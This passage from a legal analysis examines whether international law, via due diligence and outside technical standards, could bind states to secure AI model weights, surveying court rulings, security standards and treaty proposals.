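- notification of and consultation with other states, where necessary

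In paragraph 287, the Court repeated its 1997 statement that current standards must be taken into consideration, and added that such standards "may arise from binding and non-binding norms". Treaties and custom may contain these standards. Certain decisions of the climate treaties' conferences may also reflect them, as may "recommended technical norms and practices, as appropriate".

In the Court's 1997 judgment, the duty to consider current standards came from two articles of a treaty. In 2025 the Court extended the same idea to every state's duty under customary law. It cited that judgment and the 2024 ITLOS opinion but did not explain why a rule based on particular treaty wording should apply so widely.

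Several qualifications limit what paragraph 287 requires. States must take standards "into consideration", which requires less than compliance. Only "certain" conference decisions reflect a standard. The Court did not define "as appropriate", but the phrase presumably lets a judge disregard a recommendation that does not fit the risk or the state concerned. It may also let a judge give more weight to a text that governments and independent experts approved than to one an industry wrote for itself.

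Under paragraph 286, states are also expected to use readily available technology that can address a risk, but to be careful with technology that creates risks of its own. Cost "may be a crucial factor", depending on what the state can afford.

The Court explained in paragraphs 290 to 292 that a state with a strong economy and well-developed institutions must do more than one without them, and that the duty becomes more demanding as a state develops. What the duty requires depends on each state's circumstances, not simply on whether the state is developed or developing. A state without the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures, but limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption".

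Suppose an expert body recommends that gas companies install methane sensors on all their pipelines. A wealthy state where the sensors are cheap and easy to buy would struggle to explain why it never considered requiring them. A poorer state might reasonably start with its largest pipelines. Either state could also show that frequent inspections find leaks just as well.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber had been less willing to make allowances for poorer states. It held in 2011 that the duties of sponsoring states generally apply equally to developed and developing countries, because otherwise mining companies might register in whichever state had the weakest rules. But it accepted that what precaution requires can depend on a state's capabilities. The ICJ's approach is fairer to poorer governments, but it could encourage companies that can choose where to operate to move to states with weaker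 rules.

The ICJ also said that courts should determine objectively whether a state has been diligent, but it did not give a clear method. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, suggests that courts treat how well a state meets specific duties and non-binding standards as an indication of whether it is diligent overall. Repeated failures would create a rebuttable presumption against the state. Mayer compares this with the 2024 *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, in which the European Court of Human Rights found a breach based on several serious gaps in Switzerland's climate policy. The method also fits the whaling case, which Japan lost because of several failings together. Its weakness is that a government cannot know in advance how many shortcomings would lead a court to find a breach.

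Judges may also refuse to derive a specific number from a general duty. Mayer cites Judge Nolte, who wrote in a declaration attached to the climate opinion that courts cannot derive fixed emission targets from the customary duty alone, because they would then have to make climate policy.

The opinion may make it harder for states outside the climate treaties to defend themselves. The Court said that full compliance with those treaties suggests, but does not prove, that a state substantially meets its customary duties. A state that neither joins them nor co-operates in an equivalent way has the "full burden" of showing that its policies are adequate. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, asks whether this reverses the usual burden of proof. If it does, a state would have good reason to follow a widely used non-binding standard as evidence of care.

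The judges unanimously adopted the opinion's formal conclusions, a rare feat according to *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, 2025). But the statement about non-binding norms is in the Court's reasoning, not in those conclusions. The opinion is also advisory and concerns environmental harm, so whether its reasoning extends to AI is a separate question.

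### Three uses of an outside standard

A court can use a non-binding standard to interpret a treaty term, to judge whether a state was diligent, or as evidence of customary law. Each use has its own conditions and effects. Suppose an engineering association recommends double-walled tanks for chemical waste near shared rivers, and a single-walled tank leaks into a neighbouring country.

If a treaty between the two states required "safe storage", the neighbour could argue that "safe" means double-walled. It would have to show that the parties had agreed on this meaning or that engineers used the word that way. If the neighbour succeeded, the state that allowed a single-walled tank would be in breach even if it had inspected the tank every day.

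The neighbour could instead argue that the state had not taken reasonable care. It would then not need to show that either state had accepted the recommendation, but the recommendation would be only part of the evidence. The state could reply that it had inspected the tank daily and required a basin around it to catch leaks.

The neighbour could also claim that customary law now requires double walls. The neighbour would have to show that states generally require them and accept the practice as law, but the rule could then bind even states that had never heard of the engineering association.

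| Use of the standard | What the court needs | Effect on the state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a treaty term | Agreement among the parties, ordinary or technical usage, or a binding rule that applies between them | Helps to fix what the treaty requires of its parties | The meaning of "spillway" in the Indus award |
| Measuring diligence | A binding duty of care and a standard that suits the circumstances | Serves as evidence, which the state can answer by showing equal care | The European document on pulp mills |
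| Evidence of custom | General state practice and acceptance as law | Supports a rule that binds all states except persistent objectors | Environmental assessment of cross-border risks |

Customary international law can require a practice without making any particular set of technical guidelines binding, as environmental assessment shows. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ held that states may now have to assess industrial projects that could cause significant harm across a border, whether or not a treaty requires it. But it also held that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so each state decides this for itself, taking into account the project's scale and likely effects.

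The climate opinion partly separates the use of standards to assess diligence, covered in paragraph 287, from their use to identify custom. Under paragraph 288, conference decisions may also help to identify custom, but only if they reflect state practice and express a belief that the law requires it. A court must check this for each decision, so a recommendation that is relevant to diligence does not become customary law merely because a court has consulted it.

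The Seabed Disputes Chamber used the 2010 mining rules both to interpret the older rules and to measure a sponsoring state's diligence, which makes it hard to tell how much the result depended on the states' earlier approval of the best practices.

### Which outside materials may a court choose?

Critics object that courts do not explain how they select outside materials. Rioseco raises this objection to ITLOS's 2024 climate opinion, particularly its use of systemic integration, and argues that the tribunal did not explain three terms in the Vienna Convention's clause on this method.

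The tribunal did not say what makes a rule "relevant". It relied heavily on climate treaties but left out human rights treaties, although several participants had asked it to consider them. Some scholars call this selective, while others reply that the tribunal could answer the questions before it without human rights treaties. The second view may be correct, but it is hard to check without a stated test of relevance.

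ITLOS also used decisions of treaty conferences and standards from international organisations without explaining why they counted as "rules". Campbell McLachlan thinks the method excludes soft law, but Richard Gardiner, who has written a standard work on treaty interpretation, considers this debatable. Rioseco accepts that the tribunal could use non-binding texts under the UNCLOS clauses that only require states to take them into account, but objects to using them in the same way under a provision about rules. A practical objection is that governments may negotiate more guardedly if they expect courts to use a non-binding text to interpret their treaties.

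The last problem is which states count as "the parties" between whom an outside rule must apply. On a strict view, a court may use an outside treaty only if every party to the treaty it is interpreting has also joined the outside one. That could make widely ratified treaties the hardest to interpret in light of others, because a single party that had not joined the outside treaty would exclude it. On a broader view, only the states in the dispute need to have joined both. Defenders of this view argue that the strict one would cut treaties off from the rest of international law. But the broader view does not fit advisory opinions neatly, because they have no disputing parties. ITLOS once mentioned that a treaty on trade in endangered species had "near-universal adherence", which suggests a possible compromise, but it did not make this a general test.

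Rioseco suggests a simpler basis for some of the tribunal's borrowing. A court may look outside a treaty for the ordinary meaning of its words, as it would in a dictionary. The Indus panel used a 1950 handbook in a similar way. This reasoning would justify taking a definition of "greenhouse gases" from a climate treaty or a scientific report, but not using an outside text to decide how much a state must do.

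Scientific reports raise the same difficulty. ITLOS relied on reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, when it decided that the duty of diligence was "stringent". Governments review and endorse these reports, but Rioseco points out that endorsing a scientific finding is different from consenting to a legal duty. Katalin Sulyok, whom Rioseco cites, argues that a court also damages its legitimacy if its decisions contradict an accepted scientific consensus. Her argument supports using the reports to establish how serious a risk is, but a court still has to give legal reasons for how much care that risk requires.

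### Did the states consent?

India raised a more basic objection when it warned ITLOS that interpretation would extend the parties' duties beyond what they had agreed to. This objection would apply even if judges explained why they chose each source.

One reply is that states sometimes agree to duties whose content they know will change. The ICJ treated the 1977 Danube treaty this way because it imposed continuing duties. In a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan River, the Court presumed that parties who use general terms in a very long-term treaty intend the meaning of those terms to evolve. On this view, a state that agreed in UNCLOS to take "all necessary measures" against marine pollution could expect the necessary measures to change as knowledge improved.

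Another reply is that courts can measure a state's diligence by a standard without binding the state to it, because the state can take equal care in other ways. This is persuasive as long as courts consider those alternatives. If they routinely treated any departure from a recommendation as a lack of care, the recommendation would in practice become a rule that no government had accepted.

Neither reply fully answers the objection to the ICJ's 2025 reasoning. The customary duty to prevent environmental harm does not depend on a state having signed a treaty with evolving terms. A state could in principle have objected while the duty was forming, but it has no comparable way to opt out of each new technical norm that a court may later consider. It can only argue in court that the norm is inappropriate or too costly, or that its own measures are just as good.

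Judges seem to take consent more seriously when they have to decide an actual dispute. The ICJ did not let resolutions that Japan had opposed redefine the whaling convention, or let Argentina bring whole environmental treaties into the river treaty. India's position has varied with its interests. At ITLOS it objected to interpretations that would add to its duties, but in its dispute with Pakistan it relied on modern engineering practice to justify dam designs that the 1960 treaty restricted. The arbitrators held India to the limits it had accepted.

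## Does any AI security standard bind states today?

No AI security standard seems to bind any state towards other states today. Researchers and industry groups have written detailed standards for protecting model weights, and laws in the EU and some American states require developers to secure their models. But those laws put duties on companies, and no treaty seems to require states to make their developers meet a specific standard. The remaining possible source of a duty is customary international law, but governments disagree about whether the customary duty to prevent harm to other states covers computer networks.

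### Standards for protecting model weights

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to protect a developer that is a priority target of a state's hackers. The RAND report also describes 38 ways of attacking a developer and suggests preliminary measures for reaching each level.

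The levels deal directly with the theft of weights, and a treaty could cite one by number. They are hard to check, though. An inspector can count guards or test an alarm, but no ordinary test shows whether a developer could withstand a foreign intelligence service's best effort.

It is also unclear whether RAND wants the levels treated as rules. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind AI models, in a framework RAND calls "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Any standard that covers only weights leaves a gap, because a thief who learns a developer's methods may be able to build a similar model without copying any files. Some of those methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

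The most precise text, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only level 5. It is a first draft, published in March 2026 on behalf of a non-profit task force whose members include security engineers from leading developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The draft assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

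The developer would keep its most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility and on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed software could run there, and a physical limit would restrict how fast data could leave. For example, if a model's weights take up one terabyte and the outgoing link carries one megabyte per second, a thief who had beaten every other defence would still need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give the developer time to notice. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. The draft acknowledges that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

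An inspector could check many of these requirements, such as the link's capacity or whether two people are always present in the secure area. But the draft makes the developer's own chief security officer or site manager responsible for accrediting the facility, so no outsider has to confirm that it complies.

The text is also far from final. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against the most capable states. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing but say this does not imply endorsement. No government seems to have adopted the draft.

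The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has more official support. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define which attackers their safeguards should stop, including insiders and criminals, and to put suitable safeguards in place. The chapter covers unreleased model weights. Because companies set their own security goals, two signatories could comply with quite different levels of protection.

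The better-known international standards are less specific. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how an organisation should manage information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how it should manage AI systems. Independent auditors can certify compliance with either. Both let the organisation choose its safeguards after assessing its own risks, so a certificate shows that it has a working process but does not show whether it could stop a particular thief.

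ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a baseline for securing AI in 2025 that built on a British government code. The baseline includes controls on access to models, but it applies to AI systems of all kinds and does not focus on the few developers that foreign spies are most likely to target.

In its best-known work with developers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, evaluates their models, though it might seem the obvious body to write a standard for securing model weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes agreements under which CAISI evaluates models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. These evaluations measure what a model can do and what that means for national security, rather than how well the developer guards it.

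| Text | Author | Does it cover theft of weights? | How checkable is it? | Support from states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's five levels | Research institute | Yes, as its main subject | Hard to test, since each level depends on the attacker | None known |
| SL5 draft | Cross-industry task force | Yes, along with sabotage and theft of research | Many specific requirements, but the developer accredits itself | None known, though government specialists contributed |
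| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Yes | Depends on the security goal the company sets | The EU accepts it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| ETSI baseline | European standards organisation | In general terms | General requirements | The UK government wrote the code behind it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | International standards bodies | Not specifically | Auditors can certify the management process | National standards bodies approve them, and many of those are private |
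| CAISI agreements | US government body | No | They are agreements to test models, not a security standard | United States |

### Laws that bind companies

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The duty applies to models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations and to smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates. The Act does not define "adequate" in any detail, so the code of practice spells it out. A company can sign the code and use it to show compliance, or show in some other way that its security is adequate.

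California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights and how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. This is a weak domestic rule of reference, because developers must explain their approach but do not have to meet any particular standard. It resembles the UNCLOS clauses that require states to take standards "into account".

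New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act. Illinois has approved a bill that goes further by requiring outside evaluators, a requirement that legislators in California and New York considered but dropped. Of the nine laws, bills and other frameworks that CSIS compared, all but a proposal by Anthropic included security measures. One of those eight is the set of commitments that 20 AI companies, not states, signed in connection with the 2024 Seoul summit.

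None of this gives other states a legal claim. If a Californian developer ignores its published framework and loses its model weights, California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, but the law creates no duty to Brazil that Brazil could enforce.

The position is slightly different within the EU, where member states owe one another compliance with EU law and can sue one another before the Court of Justice. But the AI Act requires providers to secure these models and has the European Commission supervise them. A member state would therefore rarely be at fault for the theft of a model, and states outside the EU cannot rely on the Act.

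These laws come from only a handful of jurisdictions and do not yet show the general practice of states that custom requires. CSIS sees an "emerging global baseline" for AI oversight, but it also found that many of the same companies, experts and campaigners took part in the European and American processes, and that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent. The legislators also seem to have been protecting their own public rather than performing a legal duty to other countries.

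### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The one AI treaty that might have bound states to a security standard is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. Its initial signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but signing alone does not make a state a party.

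Article 12 requires parties to take appropriate measures to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, and mentions that these could include security requirements. It names no security standard and has no general phrase, such as "generally accepted standards", that could bring one in. It is also mainly about whether a system works as intended, and a stolen model can still do so. The R Street Institute welcomed the convention's flexibility but suggested a follow-up report with clearer benchmarks for implementation. The convention also exempts systems related to national defence.

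A court could still use an outside standard to interpret "appropriate" measures, as courts have done with loosely worded duties in other treaties. But a state complaining about stolen model weights would first have to persuade the court that a clause on reliability covers protecting them, which would be difficult.

### Is due diligence binding law in cyberspace?

Without a treaty, an injured state would have to rely on every state's general duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The ICJ stated this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), an overview from the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment: the state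 must know of the potential harm, and it must be able to prevent or reduce that harm through reasonable action. The presence of the source on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of the potential harm.

Nothing in this principle is specific to mines or the environment, which is the best argument for applying it to computers. The NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia takes this view. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of the centre's guide to cyber law, treats the duty as existing law and lists 12 states among those that agree:

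- Australia
- the Czech Republic
- Estonia
- Finland
- France
- Germany
- Italy
- Japan
- the Netherlands
- Norway
- Sweden
- Switzerland

The opposing argument relies on what states wrote at the UN. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" wrongful cyber acts from their territory, but called this a voluntary norm. In 2021 a later group added that a state should take reasonable steps once it knows of an attack or has been notified of one in good faith, but that it has no duty to monitor all activity on its networks. In 2025 the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* still referred to 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms". Sceptics ask why states kept calling the norm voluntary if they were already bound.

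The same conduct can be the subject of both a voluntary norm and a legal duty, and Brazil told the UN in July 2026 that the two are complementary. But this does not show that a legal duty exists. The United States wrote in its 2021 national position that it had not identified the state practice and legal belief needed for a general obligation of due diligence. The United Kingdom reached a similar conclusion about cyberspace that year. Some scholars agree, and accuse colleagues of urging states to accept a duty while claiming that it already exists.

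These two denials matter more than their number suggests because some of the leading AI developers are based in the United States and the United Kingdom. Even if a customary rule formed, either state could argue that it had persistently objected.

In 2026, states still disagreed about which rules bind them in cyberspace. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate on cyber law, records that the EU listed due diligence among the fundamental rules that apply there and that Estonia called it an obligation. Israel warned against automatically transferring rules that states had developed for physical domains. Russia wanted a treaty to make the voluntary norms binding, and Cuba denied that any primary rules governed due diligence in this field.

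Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, listed due diligence among the topics on which important questions about application "remain open", although many of those states regard it as binding. Its supporters have a respectable argument that the duty exists, but they have not agreed on what it requires. UNIDIR lists the duty's legal status as unresolved, along with the conduct expected of states, the knowledge they must have and the threshold of harm.

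UN cyber talks have only touched on AI security. Their 2025 final report noted a need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute, but this is far from a standard for guarding model weights. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some states have since asked the new UN forum not to duplicate AI governance discussions held elsewhere.

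### What the International Law Commission is doing

The International Law Commission, the UN's law-drafting body, may eventually settle some of this. According to its page on the topic, *Due diligence in international law*, the Commission added due diligence to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the work. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the concept's history and identifies questions for later study, but it does not offer rules that a court could apply to stolen AI model weights.

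One of those questions, whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right, could decide whether a claim over AI is possible at all. If it is, a state must take care to avoid harming others in any field. If it only describes how much care a state must take when some other rule already requires it to act, an injured state would have to find that other rule first, and showing that the home state was careless would not be enough. Ridings asked in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast whether the ICJ had opened the door to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

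Members of the Commission have urged caution about generalising from the environmental cases. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, warned that it would be tempting to use environmental and climate law as a template because it had produced the most detailed practice on the subject. He wanted the Commission to find out which elements are common to different fields. That may take a while, since the International Law Association's study group on due diligence ended its work for lack of a workable method for comparing them.

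Oyarzábal also raised two points that would help an injured state. He asked the Commission to examine what a state "ought to have known" as well as what it knew, and suggested that more technologically capable states can be expected to know more. He also questioned whether the duty should remain tied to territory when some harms have no clear location. These are one member's proposals for further study, and the Commission has not adopted them.

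### From cyber operations to AI

Most of this debate concerns attacks that come from a state's territory. A hacker's server fits the *Corfu Channel* formula quite well, since someone is using the state's territory against another state. When model weights are stolen, the theft takes place in the home state's territory, but the harm to others begins later, when the thieves use the model, perhaps from a distant country. A badly guarded data centre is therefore more like a laboratory that loses a dangerous virus than like a hacker's server.

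The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities apply only to activities that risk causing harm through their physical consequences, such as running a factory that could leak chemicals into a river. They require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or minimise the risk of it. A copied file has no physical effect on a neighbouring state until somebody uses it, so a court would have to stretch the articles to cover the copying.

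Some writers would extend the customary duty to AI. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that states "arguably" must take care when they allow developers to build and deploy AI agents on their territory, and that this covers harm from misuse as well as malfunction. The qualifier is warranted because states dispute how the duty applies in cyberspace. *From Compute to Coercion*, an abstract for a paper on covert AI operations, is more cautious. It considers how states could regulate data centres and cloud providers "where applicable", meaning where a duty of due diligence already exists, and does not claim that international law imposes this duty on companies.

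### A claim over stolen weights

Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of a powerful model from a developer and uses the model to shut down hospitals in another country. The injured state blames the developer's home state for failing to ensure proper security. If the 2025 climate opinion's approach to due diligence applied, the two states might argue about its seven elements like this:

| Element of diligence | The injured state's case | The home state's reply |
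|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | The law let the developer choose its own level of security | The law required a security plan, and the regulator could impose penalties |
| Scientific and technological information | Published research had described the method of attack | The government followed the research, but this attack combined methods in a new way |
| Relevant rules and standards | The developer fell short of RAND's level 3 | No state has adopted RAND's levels, and the developer had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate |
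| Capabilities | A rich state with expert security agencies could have done more | Even those agencies have lost secrets |
| Precaution | Uncertainty about the model's dangers was no excuse for waiting | The government acted once tests showed that the model was dangerous |
| Risk assessment | Nobody studied what criminals could do with the weights | A government institute tested the model before its release |
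| Notification and consultation | The government kept quiet after it learned of the theft | It warned other states as soon as it understood the danger |

If the home state were the United States, it would struggle to deny knowing of the general risk, because its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for preventing advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". It also could not easily deny having any control over developers, because in June 2026 it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models. CSIS reports both the plan and the directive.

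The claim would be strongest for the period after the theft. A government that knows criminals have a dangerous model and says nothing is closer to Albania's position in 1946, when it failed to warn approaching ships of the mines. Such a government should give a warning whether or not a technical standard exists. Domestic and EU reporting rules also make it more likely that a government will know. Signatories to the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the California and Illinois rules generally allow 15 days for a critical incident but only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

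For the period before the theft, the claim could fail at several points.

To deny that it had a duty, the home state would argue that the ICJ's reasoning about environmental harm does not extend to software, that states still disagree about due diligence in cyberspace, and that nobody used its territory to attack the hospitals. The injured state would reply that the Court has applied the underlying principle to naval mines and, in the *Tehran Hostages* case, to Iran's failure to protect an embassy. A court could rule for either state, but a ruling for the injured state would make new law.

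The injured state would have to show that its chosen standard was a reasonable measure of care when the theft took place. RAND's levels are influential among specialists but have no intergovernmental approval. The SL5 draft would be an even less suitable test for a theft in 2026. It is meant to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so it clearly does not imply that developers should already have reached that level.

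The most widely accepted standard, ISO/IEC 27001, might help the home state instead. If the developer held a certificate, the home state could use it to show that the company followed normal industry practice, as Uruguay did with the European document on pulp mills. The injured state would then have to explain why normal practice was not good enough for this model. It might succeed if the model was especially dangerous, but it would need evidence about the model and its defences that the home state and the developer would probably keep secret.

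To prove causation, the injured state would have to connect the government's failure to the theft, and the theft to the damage. Better rules might not have stopped the thieves, especially if they had an insider's help. The criminals might also have managed the attack with another model, including one whose weights anyone can download. The immediate cause of the damage was a crime by people the home state did not control.

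These problems affect compensation more than the finding of a breach. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although nobody had proved that its efforts would have succeeded. But the Court refused financial compensation because it could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide. Likewise, a state could lose the weights case without having to pay for the hospitals. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues more generally that liability rules confined to national territory are increasingly inadequate for AI harm that crosses borders.

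Even a strong claim needs a court with jurisdiction. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, through a special agreement, a treaty clause or a general declaration. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never made one. The compulsory procedure under UNCLOS would not help, because it covers only disputes about the law of the sea. A claim against either country over stolen model weights would therefore probably fail for lack of jurisdiction, before a court considered any security standard.

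The injured state could ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, which does not require the home state's consent. Vanuatu led the campaign that produced the climate opinion this way. An opinion could clarify whether the duty covers AI and how courts should use security standards, but it would not award damages.

The injured state could also act on its own. Just Security mentions countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's breach. These are risky when the duty is in dispute, because if the home state had no such duty, the countermeasure would be the only breach. The injured state would take less legal risk if it stopped buying the developer's services or ended voluntary cooperation with the home state, provided no treaty required it to continue. It could do either without proving that anyone had broken international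 law.

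## How could an agreement on AI make an outside security standard binding?

A single clause in an AI treaty could oblige home states to meet an outside security standard, but none of the four proposals discussed here contains one. Three call for better security at AI developers without naming a standard they must meet. The fourth keeps technical standards voluntary.

### Four proposals without a security standard

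*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, much as ICAO and the IMO audit governments rather than airlines and shipowners. To be certified, a state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The enforcement test is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering. The task force checks whether a country's system achieves 11 defined outcomes and lists the countries that do badly.

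Certified states would license the most advanced models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Firms would have to demonstrate that their systems were secure, data centres would need "robust cybersecurity measures", and regulators would require safeguards against the unauthorised copying of weights. A certified state would therefore have to protect weights in some way, but "robust" is no more precise than "appropriate" in the nuclear convention. Trager and colleagues say it is essential to update standards rapidly because the technology changes fast, yet they leave the process for creating standards to later negotiations.

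It is also unclear whether the scheme would legally bind states. Trager and colleagues point out that it does not need a treaty, and that the organisation could be a private non-profit like the one that manages internet domain names. Participating states would enforce the standard by refusing imports made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell them chips. An uncertified state would lose business even though it had broken no promise. Certification could also require each state to impose these restrictions, so that no government could leave enforcement to others. But the arrangement might collapse if one large market left.

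*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls for a treaty requiring developers that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model to undergo audits of the model, their information security and their governance. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. If they judged a model too risky, states would have to pause its development.

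Accredited private firms could carry out the security audits, but they would need a standard to audit against, and the proposal does not specify one. Scholefield and colleagues consider having it written by ISO and IEC, the safety institutes, or the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose. They suggest that standards may have to be set outside the established bodies to save time. But a text written by a few national institutes might fail the WTO's test for an international standard.

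The most detailed rules for updating an agreement are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and put most AI chips under monitoring. A technical body would propose changes to definitions and safeguards. The United States and China, as the first members of an Executive Council, could each veto these changes. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

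Even amendments to the treaty would take effect once the Council agreed. Other parties could recommend amendments but not vote on them or opt out. A party that disliked an amendment could only withdraw, which would require 12 months' notice and the removal or destruction of its large clusters of AI chips. Tacit acceptance in shipping is much less strict, since a state can object to an amendment and remain a party.

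None of the articles sets or refers to a security standard for weights, partly because the treaty aims to ban dangerous new models, which would leave fewer to steal. But Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the training limit by mid-2025, and any whose weights were still private would need guarding. The technical body could also demand copies of newly trained models. That would make it a target for thieves, and the draft requires only that it maintain "robust security practices". An appendix on what governments can do today recommends that they improve security at AI projects.

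*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), written for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes a much narrower binding agreement. It would cover loss of control over the most advanced AI systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The precedent is banking regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on shared rules only for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. A UN scientific panel would regularly review which AI systems the agreement covered. Technical standards would remain separate and voluntary.

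Stauffacher includes no duty to secure model weights, though one would seem to belong in the binding part because a stolen model is an obvious route to misuse. Through a rule of reference, the treaty could oblige states to protect weights, and the voluntary standard would define how much protection is enough.

### Three clauses for model weights

Suppose negotiators decide to use the research institute's standard from the earlier example. It requires two authorised employees to approve every access to a covered model's weights. With verbs borrowed from the law of the sea, the clause could take any of these forms:

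- "Each party shall regulate the protection of covered model weights, taking into account the Standard."
- "Each party shall adopt and enforce laws on the protection of covered model weights that are at least as effective as the Standard."
- "Each party shall conform to the Standard in protecting covered model weights, and shall secure its observance by developers under its jurisdiction."

Suppose also that one home state prefers automation, so its law lets a single employee access the weights but requires software that blocks large transfers and alerts a guard.

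| Wording | What the home state must do | Is the automated system enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "taking into account" | Have some regulation, study the standard in good faith and be able to explain any departure from it | Yes, if the government considered the two-person rule and had reasons for rejecting it |
| "at least as effective as" | Reach the same level of protection in law and enforce it | Only if it stops dishonest employees as well as the two-person rule would |
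| "conform to" | Require what the standard requires, inspect developers and penalise those that fall short | No |

Almost any government could accept a duty of "taking into account" an outside security standard. Officials would have to read the standard and leave a record that a court could examine, but a developer's security could still be weak.

"At least as effective as" the standard seems the best wording for most security measures. Developers build their systems differently, and attackers adapt, so a home state may know a better method than the one in the standard. Proving that two methods are equally good is difficult, so a treaty could require any state that uses its own method to tell the other parties in confidence and have independent experts test the method. Aviation's system of notified differences is similar, but it also allows rules weaker than the standard.

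"Conform to" is the easiest wording to check. If the standard requires two people to approve each access, an inspector can see whether they did. But if the standard has a flaw, every developer that follows it will have the same flaw. The parties could use this wording where uniformity is useful in itself, such as for how to classify models, how to report audit results and how soon to warn other governments after a theft. They could use "at least as effective as" for the rest of the standard.

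A theft alone would not prove a breach under any of these clauses. Under the two stronger wordings, though, a home state that passed a good law but never inspected anyone would be in breach.

An agreement would also need to define "covered". The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 training operations. Stauffacher's range goes up to 10^27, a million times the lowest figure, and Stauffacher would also require a model to have shown exceptional capabilities. A low threshold would burden many small developers, while a very high one might cover only a few models in two or three countries.

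A developer may keep copies of its weights in data centres abroad. A clause that bound only the developer's home state would leave the security of those copies to whatever law the host country had. The clause should therefore also bind any state where a developer stores covered weights.

The proposals disagree about whether to cover military systems. Trager and colleagues leave them out because they expect progress on arms control to be slow, while Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include them. A military exemption might be hard to limit. Stauffacher warns that armed forces have begun to rely on commercial data centres, so a government could claim the exemption for one that mostly serves civilian customers.

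### A standard that changes every year

Suppose the institute publishes a new edition every January, and the treaty enters into force in January 2028 with a static reference to that year's edition. By January 2033, the institute would have published five newer editions, each presumably responding to new kinds of attack, but the treaty duty would be the same. Amending the treaty by explicit acceptance could be far too slow. If the amendment took as long as the 2005 amendment to the nuclear convention, the institute would publish about ten more editions before it took effect.

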